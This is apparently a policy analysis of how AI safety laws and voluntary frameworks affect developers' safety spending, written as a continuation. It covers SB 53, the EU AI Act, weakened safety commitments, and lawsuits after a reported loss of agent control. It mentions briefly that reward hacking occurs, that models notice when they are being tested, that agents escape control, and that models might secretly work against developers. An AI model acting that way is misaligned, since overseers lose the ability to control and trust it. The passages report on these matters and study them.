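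The data end too early to settle the question for the AI Act. They cover only ten months of its duties for general-purpose models and stop before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to restrict access to models and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Figueiredo (2026) reports that the study itself warned that enforcement could create barriers later.

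The likely cost of compliance gives developers little reason to stay out of the EU. One of GovAI's cases is a 71-day delay to the web version of Claude 3 Opus there. If a model would earn $3 million a week in the EU (an invented figure), a delay of that length would cost about $30 million in revenue, many times The Future Society's €1.4 million estimate for testing and paperwork on the largest models. A developer is more likely to delay a release because it doesn't know what the law requires, or because the compliance work takes time.

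Studies of European releases also have to exclude delays with other causes. GovAI notes that American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos, and that other models went only to selected organisations. Counting those cases as responses to the AI Act would exaggerate its effect. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that a company never releases.

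### Other ways to choose whom a law covers

Revenue tests exempt small developers, for whom a fixed compliance cost would be heavy. But they don't solve the problem of drift if a developer must also exceed a compute threshold, as it must for most of California's duties to apply. A company with $10 billion in revenue and no model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations has no duties under such a rule. Anthropic (2026) also keeps both tests in its June proposal, though it would cover a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development even if its revenue is low. This would include well-funded laboratories with little to sell yet.

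Lowering the compute threshold helps only temporarily. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, cutting the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations offsets about 15 months of that decline. To keep covering the same capability, the threshold would have to fall sixfold every year, and it would soon cover small companies and many harmless models. If legislators instead want to cover the most advanced models at any given time, the threshold may not need to fall at all.

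The laws also differ in how a threshold can be changed. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust its threshold as technology changes, without new legislation. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. McCandlish says the 10²⁶ limit left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, though Anthropic has no access to other developers' training figures.

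Under the AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its abilities and its number of users. A developer therefore gains less by keeping a model just below 10²⁵ operations, and it may prepare for the extra duties before the Commission imposes them. Before designating a model, officials have to know that it exists and what it can do, which takes expertise and time.

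A capability-based trigger would apply the duties to any model that does well enough on certain tests, however much computing it used. Anthropic's proposal suggests that this may make sense later. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires further tests, so developers of weak models would bear some cost too. A cheap screening test for every model, with full evaluations only for those that score above a set level, would limit that cost.

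Some measures are also easier for developers to game than others. In November 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Kaplan objects that loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. By 机器之心's figures, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before OpenAI's more capable o3. GPT-4.5 has the lower loss (0.876 against 0.902), which should make it the better model, but it scores 137 on a combined index of capability, against 149 for o3.

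A developer could also make its model's loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for a low loss. To look weaker on the capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor could catch that lie more easily than a manipulated loss.

A limit on pretraining alone might push developers towards riskier methods. Kaplan expects them to respond by training smaller base models and using much more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task. Among four recent Claude models, the automated score for misbehaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

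## From voluntary commitments to required documents

A developer whose models stay above the thresholds must produce the documents the law requires. If its safety budget is fixed, that work displaces other safety work. Open-ended research is the easiest to put off because no law sets a deadline for it.

For example, a developer with a safety budget of $100 million might spend $50 million on tests, $45 million on research and $5 million on documents and audits (invented figures). A new law raises the cost of documents and audits to $12 million in its first year, so research spending falls to $38 million. After four years of practice, documents and audits cost $8 million. The $4 million in savings goes back to research only if managers move it there and the company can still find people to do the work.

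### Why a developer might promise less

Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework. A company that wrote an ambitious framework when nobody could enforce it now has a reason to write a modest one. Customers and recruits also give a company less credit for its framework once every large rival has to publish one.

In an invented example, a developer always gives outside experts at least four weeks to test a model. It gives them at least six weeks for 90% of its models and at least eight weeks for 60%. Each week of testing it promises in its framework earns it goodwill worth $200,000 per model, and breaking the promise costs it $1 million in embarrassment. The table shows the expected gain per model, in thousands of dollars.

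| Situation | Promise 4 weeks | Promise 6 weeks | Promise 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 800 | 1,100 | **1,200** |
| $1 million fine for a broken promise | 800 | **1,000** | 800 |
| Same fine, but a promised week earns only $80,000 | **320** | 280 | −160 |

The best promise falls from eight weeks of testing to six and then to four, while the actual amount of testing stays the same. Testing would fall too if managers began to treat the promise as their target.

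Microsoft seems to have replaced a voluntary standard with a lower legal one. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares the versions of Microsoft's framework. The company first promised to discuss improvements every six months, but since February 2026 it has promised to do so at least every twelve months. Microsoft's list of changes describes this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". California requires a yearly review, and the EU's Code of Practice sets the same minimum. The change probably saves Microsoft a few meetings at most, but a company could cut an expensive commitment in the same way.

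This lowers spending across the industry only if the legal minimum is low enough. Suppose a careful developer spends $100 million on safety, $15 million of it only to stand out from a careless rival that spends $30 million. A law then makes both look equally respectable, so the careful developer drops the $15 million, while the rival raises its spending to the legal minimum. Their combined spending falls from $130 million to $125 million if the minimum is $40 million, but rises to $165 million if the minimum is $80 million.

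### Why publication might lead to more safety work

Required publication can also put pressure on careless companies, because anyone can then compare their documents with their rivals'. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators.

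A published commitment can also give safety staff more influence inside the company. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the revision of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he reports that the company's researchers prioritized classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons largely because its policy called for them. Making the classifiers work took help from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal made that help easier to get. When someone later proposed loosening the safeguards, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public report.

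Karnofsky also says the policy led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights, perhaps instead of making many small improvements to general security. He warns that demanding rules can take safety staff away from their top priorities and lead people to comply with a rule's wording without serving its purpose. This is an insider's account by someone who wanted fewer rigid commitments. The policy was voluntary, so these problems can arise without a law.

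### Changes in the developers' safety frameworks

Zhu's study is the most detailed record of how developers' promises have changed. It collects every public version Zhu could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment, producing 710 entries.

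The coding had three steps:

1. Find each commitment from the old version in the new one, and look for commitments that are new.
2. Decide whether the developer kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. A change counts as material if it affects the commitment's scope, trigger, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequences. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, for instance, but rewording at the same strength is not.
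3. Check whether the developer's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post, would tell a reader about the change.

Developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of these (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. For example, DeepMind had defined one danger level partly by AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. The next version of its commitments refers only to "historical rates", although DeepMind said it had sharpened its definitions. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, but the next version of its commitments leaves third-party testing to the company's discretion.

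The 75% figure leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. If additions count as strengthening, slightly less than half of all material changes weakened the frameworks. A third of the additions come from Meta's 2026 revision. Zhu also counted a change as weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

Developers gave some explanation for eight of the twelve revisions, while xAI explained none of its four. The explanations for those eight left out 64% of the material changes. In 34% of the changes, the developer mentioned the kind of commitment but not what had happened to it, and in the other 30% it mentioned neither. If both kinds of omission count, developers left 70% of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. If only the changes they didn't mention at all count, the figures are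 nearly equal, at 33% and 30%.

AI models did all the independent coding. Anthropic's Claude coded the entries first. Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after spot-checking 45 and correcting one. Claude then repeated the coding three times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 entries where any run disagreed. Fresh copies of the model coded those entries again without seeing the earlier answers, and two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty.

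On that sample, the two models agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and on their direction. Agreement was much lower on whether the developer had announced a change. It was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. The finding about weakening is therefore firmer than the one about unannounced changes. But Zhu was the only human coder, and models from one company may share the same mistakes.

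### Before and after California's law

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and Zhu compares the revisions on either side of that date.

| Revisions published | Weakening share of changes to existing commitments | Share of changes not fully announced |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 January 2026 | 78% (113 of 144) | 60% (92 of 153) |
| After 1 January 2026 | 72% (117 of 162) | 67% (160 of 239) |

Zhu draws no causal conclusion from these figures, since the second column compares only three revisions with five. The two periods also cover a different mix of companies, as OpenAI's only revision came before the law and those of Meta, Microsoft and Naver came after it. Without Meta, the later weakening share is 77%, almost the same as before.

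Among the three developers that revised their frameworks both before and after the law took effect, the weakening share fell from 74% to 38% at DeepMind but rose from 82% to 93% at Anthropic and from 59% to 71% at xAI. The effective date is also a poor dividing line. xAI published a renamed framework on 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect, so that revision counts as "before" even though it may well have been preparation for the law.

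None of these figures measures spending, and a company can weaken a commitment while spending more on safety. Meta's old framework ruled out releasing a model that reached its "high" risk level. The new one allows release if Meta can show that its safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. This commitment is weaker, but Meta may have to spend more on those safeguards than it would have spent on leaving the model unreleased. A company can also keep its framework unchanged while halving the team that carries it out. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* summarises an international scientific report that found implementation of the frameworks mixed and hard to verify from outside.

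### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, more than any other developer in Zhu's study. The early versions set levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards required at each. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause the model's training or release.

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. Anthropic was the first major developer to set out such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic wrote in the announcement that the law ensured that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Its older policy remained voluntary, and on 24 February 2026 the company dropped the commitment to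 pause from that policy.

It did so openly and published a long explanation. But SB 53 requires a developer to justify changes only to the framework it publishes under the law, and Anthropic had designated its compliance framework for that purpose. The law therefore probably did little to constrain the document in which Anthropic had made its most expensive promise.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

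- **Unclear evidence.** Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial didn't settle how dangerous they were. That made it hard to persuade others to act.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on safety and now gave priority to competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards that one company can't build alone.** The research organisation RAND considers the highest level of protection against theft "currently not possible", and expects that developers would need help from national security agencies.

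Karnofsky adds that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher danger levels, the company would have had to stop or slow down, so they were under enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't believe that any leading developer would pause for long on its own because of such a policy.

These reasons resemble the race models, in which a developer that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals. They also make SB 53 an unlikely cause of the change, which Karnofsky began pushing for in February 2025, seven months before the governor signed the law.

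Critics objected both to the change and to how Anthropic had described the old policy. One commenter on Karnofsky's post says Anthropic employees told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and regards the revision as a broken promise. Karnofsky replies in part that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, but accepts that the company let people think the policy was more binding than it was. Williams and Freund worry in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies will use its decision as an excuse. They still prefer an honest statement of Anthropic's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep.

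Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but changed how it plans future ones. Previously, it planned strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors did less. Now it plans weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. It also promised two new kinds of document, a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The company may therefore write more about safety than before while committing to less. Karnofsky expects the list of goals to make safety work more effective because staff can reach them.

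According to Zhu's comparison, Anthropic's explanation discusses the pause at length but does not fully announce 58 of the revision's 86 material changes, including 27 that it does not mention at all. One of the 27 is the removal of a promise to keep a list of further abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up versions showing every change for five smaller revisions, but not for this one, the largest.

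Anthropic also removed its commitments on security audits from its voluntary policy without announcing the change. In the old text, the company promised plans for independent checks of its risk assessments, audits of a sample of its security controls, and regular attacks by outside experts. A shorter passage in the compliance framework now describes security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The new wording leaves out most of the detail, but California may be able to enforce it, whereas it could not enforce the old text. Neither document shows whether Anthropic now pays for more or fewer audits.

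Outsiders also can't see exactly when Anthropic added the passage to its compliance framework. Anthropic had revised the framework three times by July 2026 and removed the earlier versions from its website. Its list of changes includes new risk tiers and danger thresholds, but readers can't compare the texts.

To prevent such gaps, Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change and its direction. California now requires developers to justify revisions to their frameworks, but not to list what changed. The EU's Code calls for a changelog that states how and why the framework changed, but a general description is enough to comply. A full list would take little extra work, since the people who edit the framework already know what they changed.

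### Scores for the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve developers' frameworks in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. They used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that adopted the best practice already in use among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

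The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The best practices combined scored 75% in that area, against a median of 20%. A developer could close much of this gap by copying rules from other industries. But even the best practices combined scored only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, partly because the methods are still under development. If a law pushes companies towards whatever raises their scores fastest, they may improve their governance documents long before they get better at measuring risk.

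A broader index gives mixed evidence of progress since then. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their frameworks and on how they handle current harms, risk assessment, governance and other areas. The table compares its grades with those in the *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the edition in between. Scores follow the American school scale, on which 4.0 is an A.

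| Company | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D | D− |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | D | F |

Six of the seven companies improved over the whole year, but since the winter edition four have fallen and only Meta has risen. Neither comparison is sound evidence for or against SB 53, because the institute changed its indicators between editions. For example, it judged information sharing on five indicators in July 2025 and on ten a year later.

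The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company's overall score can still rise in the same year if better reporting adds more points than weakening or dropping a commitment removes. The index therefore can't show whether a company has moved money from safety research to reporting.

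### Symbolic compliance

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman used employers' responses to the civil rights laws of the 1960s to develop a theory of how organisations respond to a law by creating documents and offices. The laws banned discrimination but left unclear how employers had to comply. Many employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened special offices and set up complaint procedures. These measures showed courts and regulators that the employer took the law seriously, whether or not its hiring and pay became fairer. In a 1992 article, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, Edelman argued that companies are most likely to respond this way if a law is vague, regulates procedures more than results, and is hard to enforce.

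Edelman later described how personnel managers and lawyers spread the same policies from one employer to the next until the policies seemed the normal way to comply. Courts then began to treat having such a policy as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, so employers had in effect helped to decide what the law required of them.

AI regulation shares some of these features. California regulates what developers write more than how safe their models are, and it took the idea of the framework from the developers. If judges came to rely heavily on the audits that SB 813 lets them consider, a developer could protect itself better by passing those audits than by doing research that no auditor looks at.

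Karnofsky observes that lawmakers find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. Developers that weaken their voluntary standards may therefore also lower the legal minimum in the long run.

There is too little evidence from AI companies to say whether their compliance is symbolic. Zhu considers a related theory by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, in which organisations separate the formal rules they display from the work they do. This would explain why developers announce changes that strengthen their rules more readily than changes that weaken them. But that difference almost disappears under the narrower definition of silence, and Zhu did not study the work itself. The difference may also arise because the people who write the announcements are proud of the new measures.

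Symbolic measures can become real ones. The staff of an anti-discrimination office may believe in its purpose and press managers to change how they hire, and a developer's compliance team could do the same for safety. In that case, a law might produce mostly paperwork in its first year and better safeguards several years later. This may depend on whether the team can delay a release and whether its budget pays for tests as well as reports.

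Developers could publish some of this information themselves. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to a minimum number of staff or amount of investment for its published safety goals. Outsiders could then check the commitment against the company's accounts, though the check would be reliable only if the company didn't relabel other work as safety to reach the minimum.

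## Delay, doubt and enforcement

A compliance team's budget also depends on whether managers expect the law to last and to be enforced. A developer may put off spending if it thinks the government will delay or repeal the law, and may never spend if it thinks breaches will go unpunished. These expectations can change within weeks, so spending can rise or fall even when the text of the law stays the same.

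### When it pays to wait

Suppose a law due to start in a year will require a developer to log and check every training run. The developer can build the necessary system now for $10 million, or wait to see whether the law survives and, if it does, build the system in a hurry for $14 million (the figures are invented). Either way, it can't recover the money once it's spent.

If there is a 40% chance that the law will be struck down or repealed, waiting costs an average of $8.4 million (60% of $14 million), which is $1.6 million less than building now. Economists call this saving the "option value" of waiting. The developer therefore waits, even though it thinks the law will probably survive.

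The decision changes if the system is useful without the law, perhaps because customers want the records. The table shows the average net cost in millions of dollars.

| Chance that the law falls | Build now, system useless without the law | Build now, system worth $6 million without the law | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.0 | 8.8 | 11.2 |
| 40% | 10.0 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| 60% | 10.0 | 6.4 | 5.6 |

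Let I be the cost of building now, W the cost of building later and V what the system is worth without the law. Waiting is cheaper if the chance that the law falls is greater than

(W − I) / (W − V).

The figure is 29% if the system is useless without the law and 50% if it would still be worth $6 million. Low spending before a law takes effect is therefore weak evidence that a developer plans to ignore it.

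Doubt about whether a law will last also affects what a developer buys. The developer can end a consultant's contract after three months, but a records system or a permanent team is much harder to undo. It may therefore keep paying consultants' daily rates for longer, which postpones the fall in costs that usually follows the set-up year.

Other developers have good reasons to act early. Auditors and evaluators are scarce, so starting late may cost far more than the extra $4 million in the example. One compliance system may also satisfy several laws. If Illinois repealed its act, a developer could still use most of its compliance work in California and New York. But a federal law that overrode all three state laws would leave the EU's requirements as the developer's only legal reason to keep the system.

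Some compliance work changes the model itself, and a developer may then apply the change everywhere. Since August 2026 the EU has required AI companies to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, Anthropic put its text watermark into its models worldwide and linked the decision to the EU AI Act. The firm adds that Anthropic may mainly have wanted to save computing power, because running different versions in different regions takes a lot of it.

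### Delays in Europe and attempts to override state laws

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. A developer that cared only about fines could have put off much of the work until the summer of 2026 and saved a year's running costs. But developers had other reasons to comply, such as their reputation and their relations with the officials who would soon supervise them. Slaughter and May also reports that providers feel pressure to sign the EU's codes of practice, from the Commission's AI Office and because competitors have signed.

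The EU delayed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Most of the rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The European Commission proposed to start the rules only once such support was available, with a maximum delay of 16 months for sensitive uses like hiring and policing, and 12 months for AI built into products such as medical devices.

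The final version dropped the link to the standards and set a fixed later date. A fixed date gives companies less reason to wait, because they know when the duties will start. But Slaughter and May found that the standards were still missing in September 2026, so a company that builds its system early may have to rebuild it.

The rules for high-risk systems were delayed, but those for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, including the start of enforcement. The same simplification package also added a ban on apps that create fake nude images of people. Still, the delay may lead companies to doubt the next deadline. In the example above, a developer that raised its estimate of the chance of repeal from 20% to 40% would switch from building to waiting, unless the system had other uses.

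In the United States, doubt about state AI rules comes mostly from federal efforts to override them. The Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill in July 2025. Supporters of the ban tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, and 36 state attorneys general objected in a letter described in *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). By October 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opposed three federal attempts to block state rules, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

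None of the attempts had removed California's SB 53 by late 2026. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a comprehensive federal bill was still before Congress in mid-November, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Illinois's audit duty is the most exposed of the main state duties to being overridden, because it does not start until January 2028 and Congress could act before then. The six signatories of the White House accord have little reason to wait for Congress, since they have promised to hire external auditors anyway.

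A developer can also ask a court to stop a law. Days before a separate California law on training data took effect in January 2026, xAI sued to block it. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Publishing a trade secret to comply with a law is very hard to reverse, because rivals would still know the secret if a court later struck down the law.

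### When a fine is large enough

A developer that looks only at money will comply with a rule if

p × F + L > C.

Here p is the chance that the authorities detect and punish a breach, F is the fine, L is the reputation and sales the developer expects to lose, and C is what it saves by not complying.

Under SB 53, the fine, F, is at most $1 million per violation, or about 0.006% of the $16.3 billion Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026. A large developer risks the fine if it fails to publish required documents, makes materially false statements about its compliance or fails to report an incident, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Only the attorney general can sue for it.

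The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for those six months is $489 million, and a fine based on the full year could be much larger.

The table shows how likely punishment would have to be for the maximum fine alone to outweigh the saving.

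| Saving from not complying | One SB 53 violation ($1 million) | EU fine ($489 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 30% | 0.06% |
| $3 million | Never enough | 0.6% |
| $23 million | Never enough | 4.7% |

The comparison understates California's penalties, because several violations could bring several fines, and may overstate the EU's, because the Commission may impose far less than its maximum. SB 53 also requires less, so a developer saves less by breaking it. A developer that finds its own framework too expensive can usually change it legally.

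For a large developer, lost business probably matters more than California's fine. Suppose a public breach cost Anthropic 0.1% of half a year's revenue, or $16.3 million. If the chance of detection were 20%, the expected loss of business would be about $3.3 million and the expected fine $200,000. Together they would outweigh a saving of $3 million, though the fine alone would not.

Customers can react only if they know which company broke the rule. California's emergency services office will begin publishing yearly summaries of critical safety incidents by January 2027, but The National Law Review notes that these will be anonymized. They may help researchers and legislators without harming any company's reputation.

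The chance of detection may be rising. SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report problems, and it lets whistleblowers who win a retaliation case recover their lawyers' fees. California's attorney general is also building in-house expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. Officials with that expertise are more likely to notice what a safety report leaves out.

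### Allegations, investigations and lawsuits

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation of an SB 53 breach about six weeks after the law took effect. It claimed that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without following the company's own safety framework. OpenAI disputed the claim. Fortune (2026) reported that the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law demands so little. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but did not announce an investigation.

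The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 drew a much stronger reaction. In August, 15 states jointly demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California opened a formal investigation in September and had served a subpoena by early October.

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, claiming that the company misled the public about its safety and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). Both legal grounds are much older and broader than SB 53.

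The state wants $2,500 for each violation from each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of the roughly 80 times OpenAI reportedly lost control of its agents, each defendant would owe about $200,000. The other demands could cost far more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. A court order could directly force OpenAI to spend money on safety, whereas a fine only discourages future breaches.

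OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the claims.

Four days before the state sued, Public Citizen and three other private groups filed a similar suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders rather than damages. SB 53 gives outsiders no right to sue over breaches of its safety duties, so the groups had to rely on the more general Unfair Competition Law.

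OpenAI says it has been "investing significantly more" in safeguards since the July attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California Sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It has not said how much more. The statement also does not show how much of the increase is a response to regulation, because the attack itself gave OpenAI reason enough to spend more, and the investigation, the accord and the lawsuit all followed within four months.

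The lawsuit may also discourage openness. OpenAI told the attorney general's office about the 80 or so cases, and the number then appeared in the complaint and at Bonta's press conference. Another developer might respond by looking less hard for such cases or describing them more vaguely. SB 53 fines developers for failing to report a critical safety incident, but a $1 million fine may be a small risk compared with a state lawsuit. Treating prompt, complete reports more leniently would reduce this problem, though some careless companies would also receive lighter penalties.

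### Progress on the White House accord

The White House accord relies almost entirely on reputation. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that it carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. In the formula above, F is zero, and L is small if outsiders cannot see what the auditor found.

The signatories have nevertheless accepted deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each must have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and must announce a timetable for its technical controls. Their internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, but the companies will only "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then, according to CNA. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can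 therefore meet the December deadline for an auditor by signing a contract, and most of the cost may come later.

OpenAI had taken a visible step by mid-November. It signed agreements with four outside organisations and said that their work supports its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
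- **METR** will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Safety researchers complain that this is less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have narrow assignments, that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*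 (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the agreements may well satisfy the accord, though not Altman's earlier pledge. If so, the accord's standard is easier to meet than the one OpenAI had set itself. But Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and the chosen organisations are credible.

### How long the effect of enforcement lasts

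Pollution control offers better evidence on how companies respond to enforcement. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examined water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine cut a state's violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, apparently because the fine convinced them that the regulator was serious about enforcement. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

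If AI developers react as paper mills do, a judgment against OpenAI could also raise safety spending at Anthropic, Google and Meta. A study that used those companies as a comparison group would underestimate the judgment's effect. The parallel is loose, though, because a state has many paper mills and its regulators deal with them routinely, so a mill can learn a good deal about its own risk from another mill's fine. There are only a few leading AI developers, and each may believe that it would never have an accident like OpenAI's.

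The effect of monitoring can last a much shorter time. Many American air-quality monitors used to run only one day in six, on a schedule published in advance. Zou (2021, *Unwatched Pollution*) used satellite data to show that air in monitored areas was dirtier on the other five days. Local authorities also issued more pollution warnings on monitored days, which suggests they helped time the reductions.

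An AI developer that knows the date of its yearly audit could borrow staff from other teams for a month, bring its records up to date and then send everyone back. Spending would peak every year without much lasting improvement. Unannounced checks, or evaluators who work inside the company all year, make this harder. They cost more, but they also show how the developer behaves when it isn't preparing for an audit.

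### The ratchet effect

A regulator that watches a company closely may also learn what the company could do under a stricter rule. Companies that expect the regulator to use this knowledge to tighten the rules may hold back improvements or keep them secret. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Suppose a developer can spend $5 million on a better testing method that would cut the cost of meeting a safety floor by $4 million a year (invented figures). If the floor stays the same for five years, the developer gains $15 million. If the regulator raises the floor after one year and the saving disappears, the developer loses $1 million and would rather not develop the method.

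The regulator could promise to keep the floor unchanged for two years. The developer would then gain $3 million, and the public would get the stricter standard a year later. But AI changes quickly, and by the end of the two years the rule could be far out of date for the models it covers.

American carmakers may have reasoned this way. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest of them and their trade association of conspiring since 1953 to hold back pollution-control equipment. The companies had allegedly agreed that none of them would install a new device before the others. If one carmaker had proved that a device worked, regulators could have required it on every car. The companies settled the case without a trial, so no court established what they had done or why.

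Competition can make the ratchet a reason to innovate. Puller (2006), in *The Strategic Use of Innovation to Influence Regulatory Standards*, shows that a firm may develop a cleaner technology because it expects regulators to require that technology of everyone. If the stricter rule costs the innovator $2 million and its rivals $20 million each, the innovator may win enough business from them to profit overall. This strategy works best if the firms' costs differ and they cannot agree to hold back innovation.

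AI regulation gives developers reasons to expect a ratchet, in which the safety work they do now leads to stricter rules later. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for future policy, so a developer that reports its tests in detail helps legislators justify such rules. The accord also mentions that its measures may one day become law, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If a signatory hires a large audit team this year, a later law may require it and every other developer to keep one permanently.

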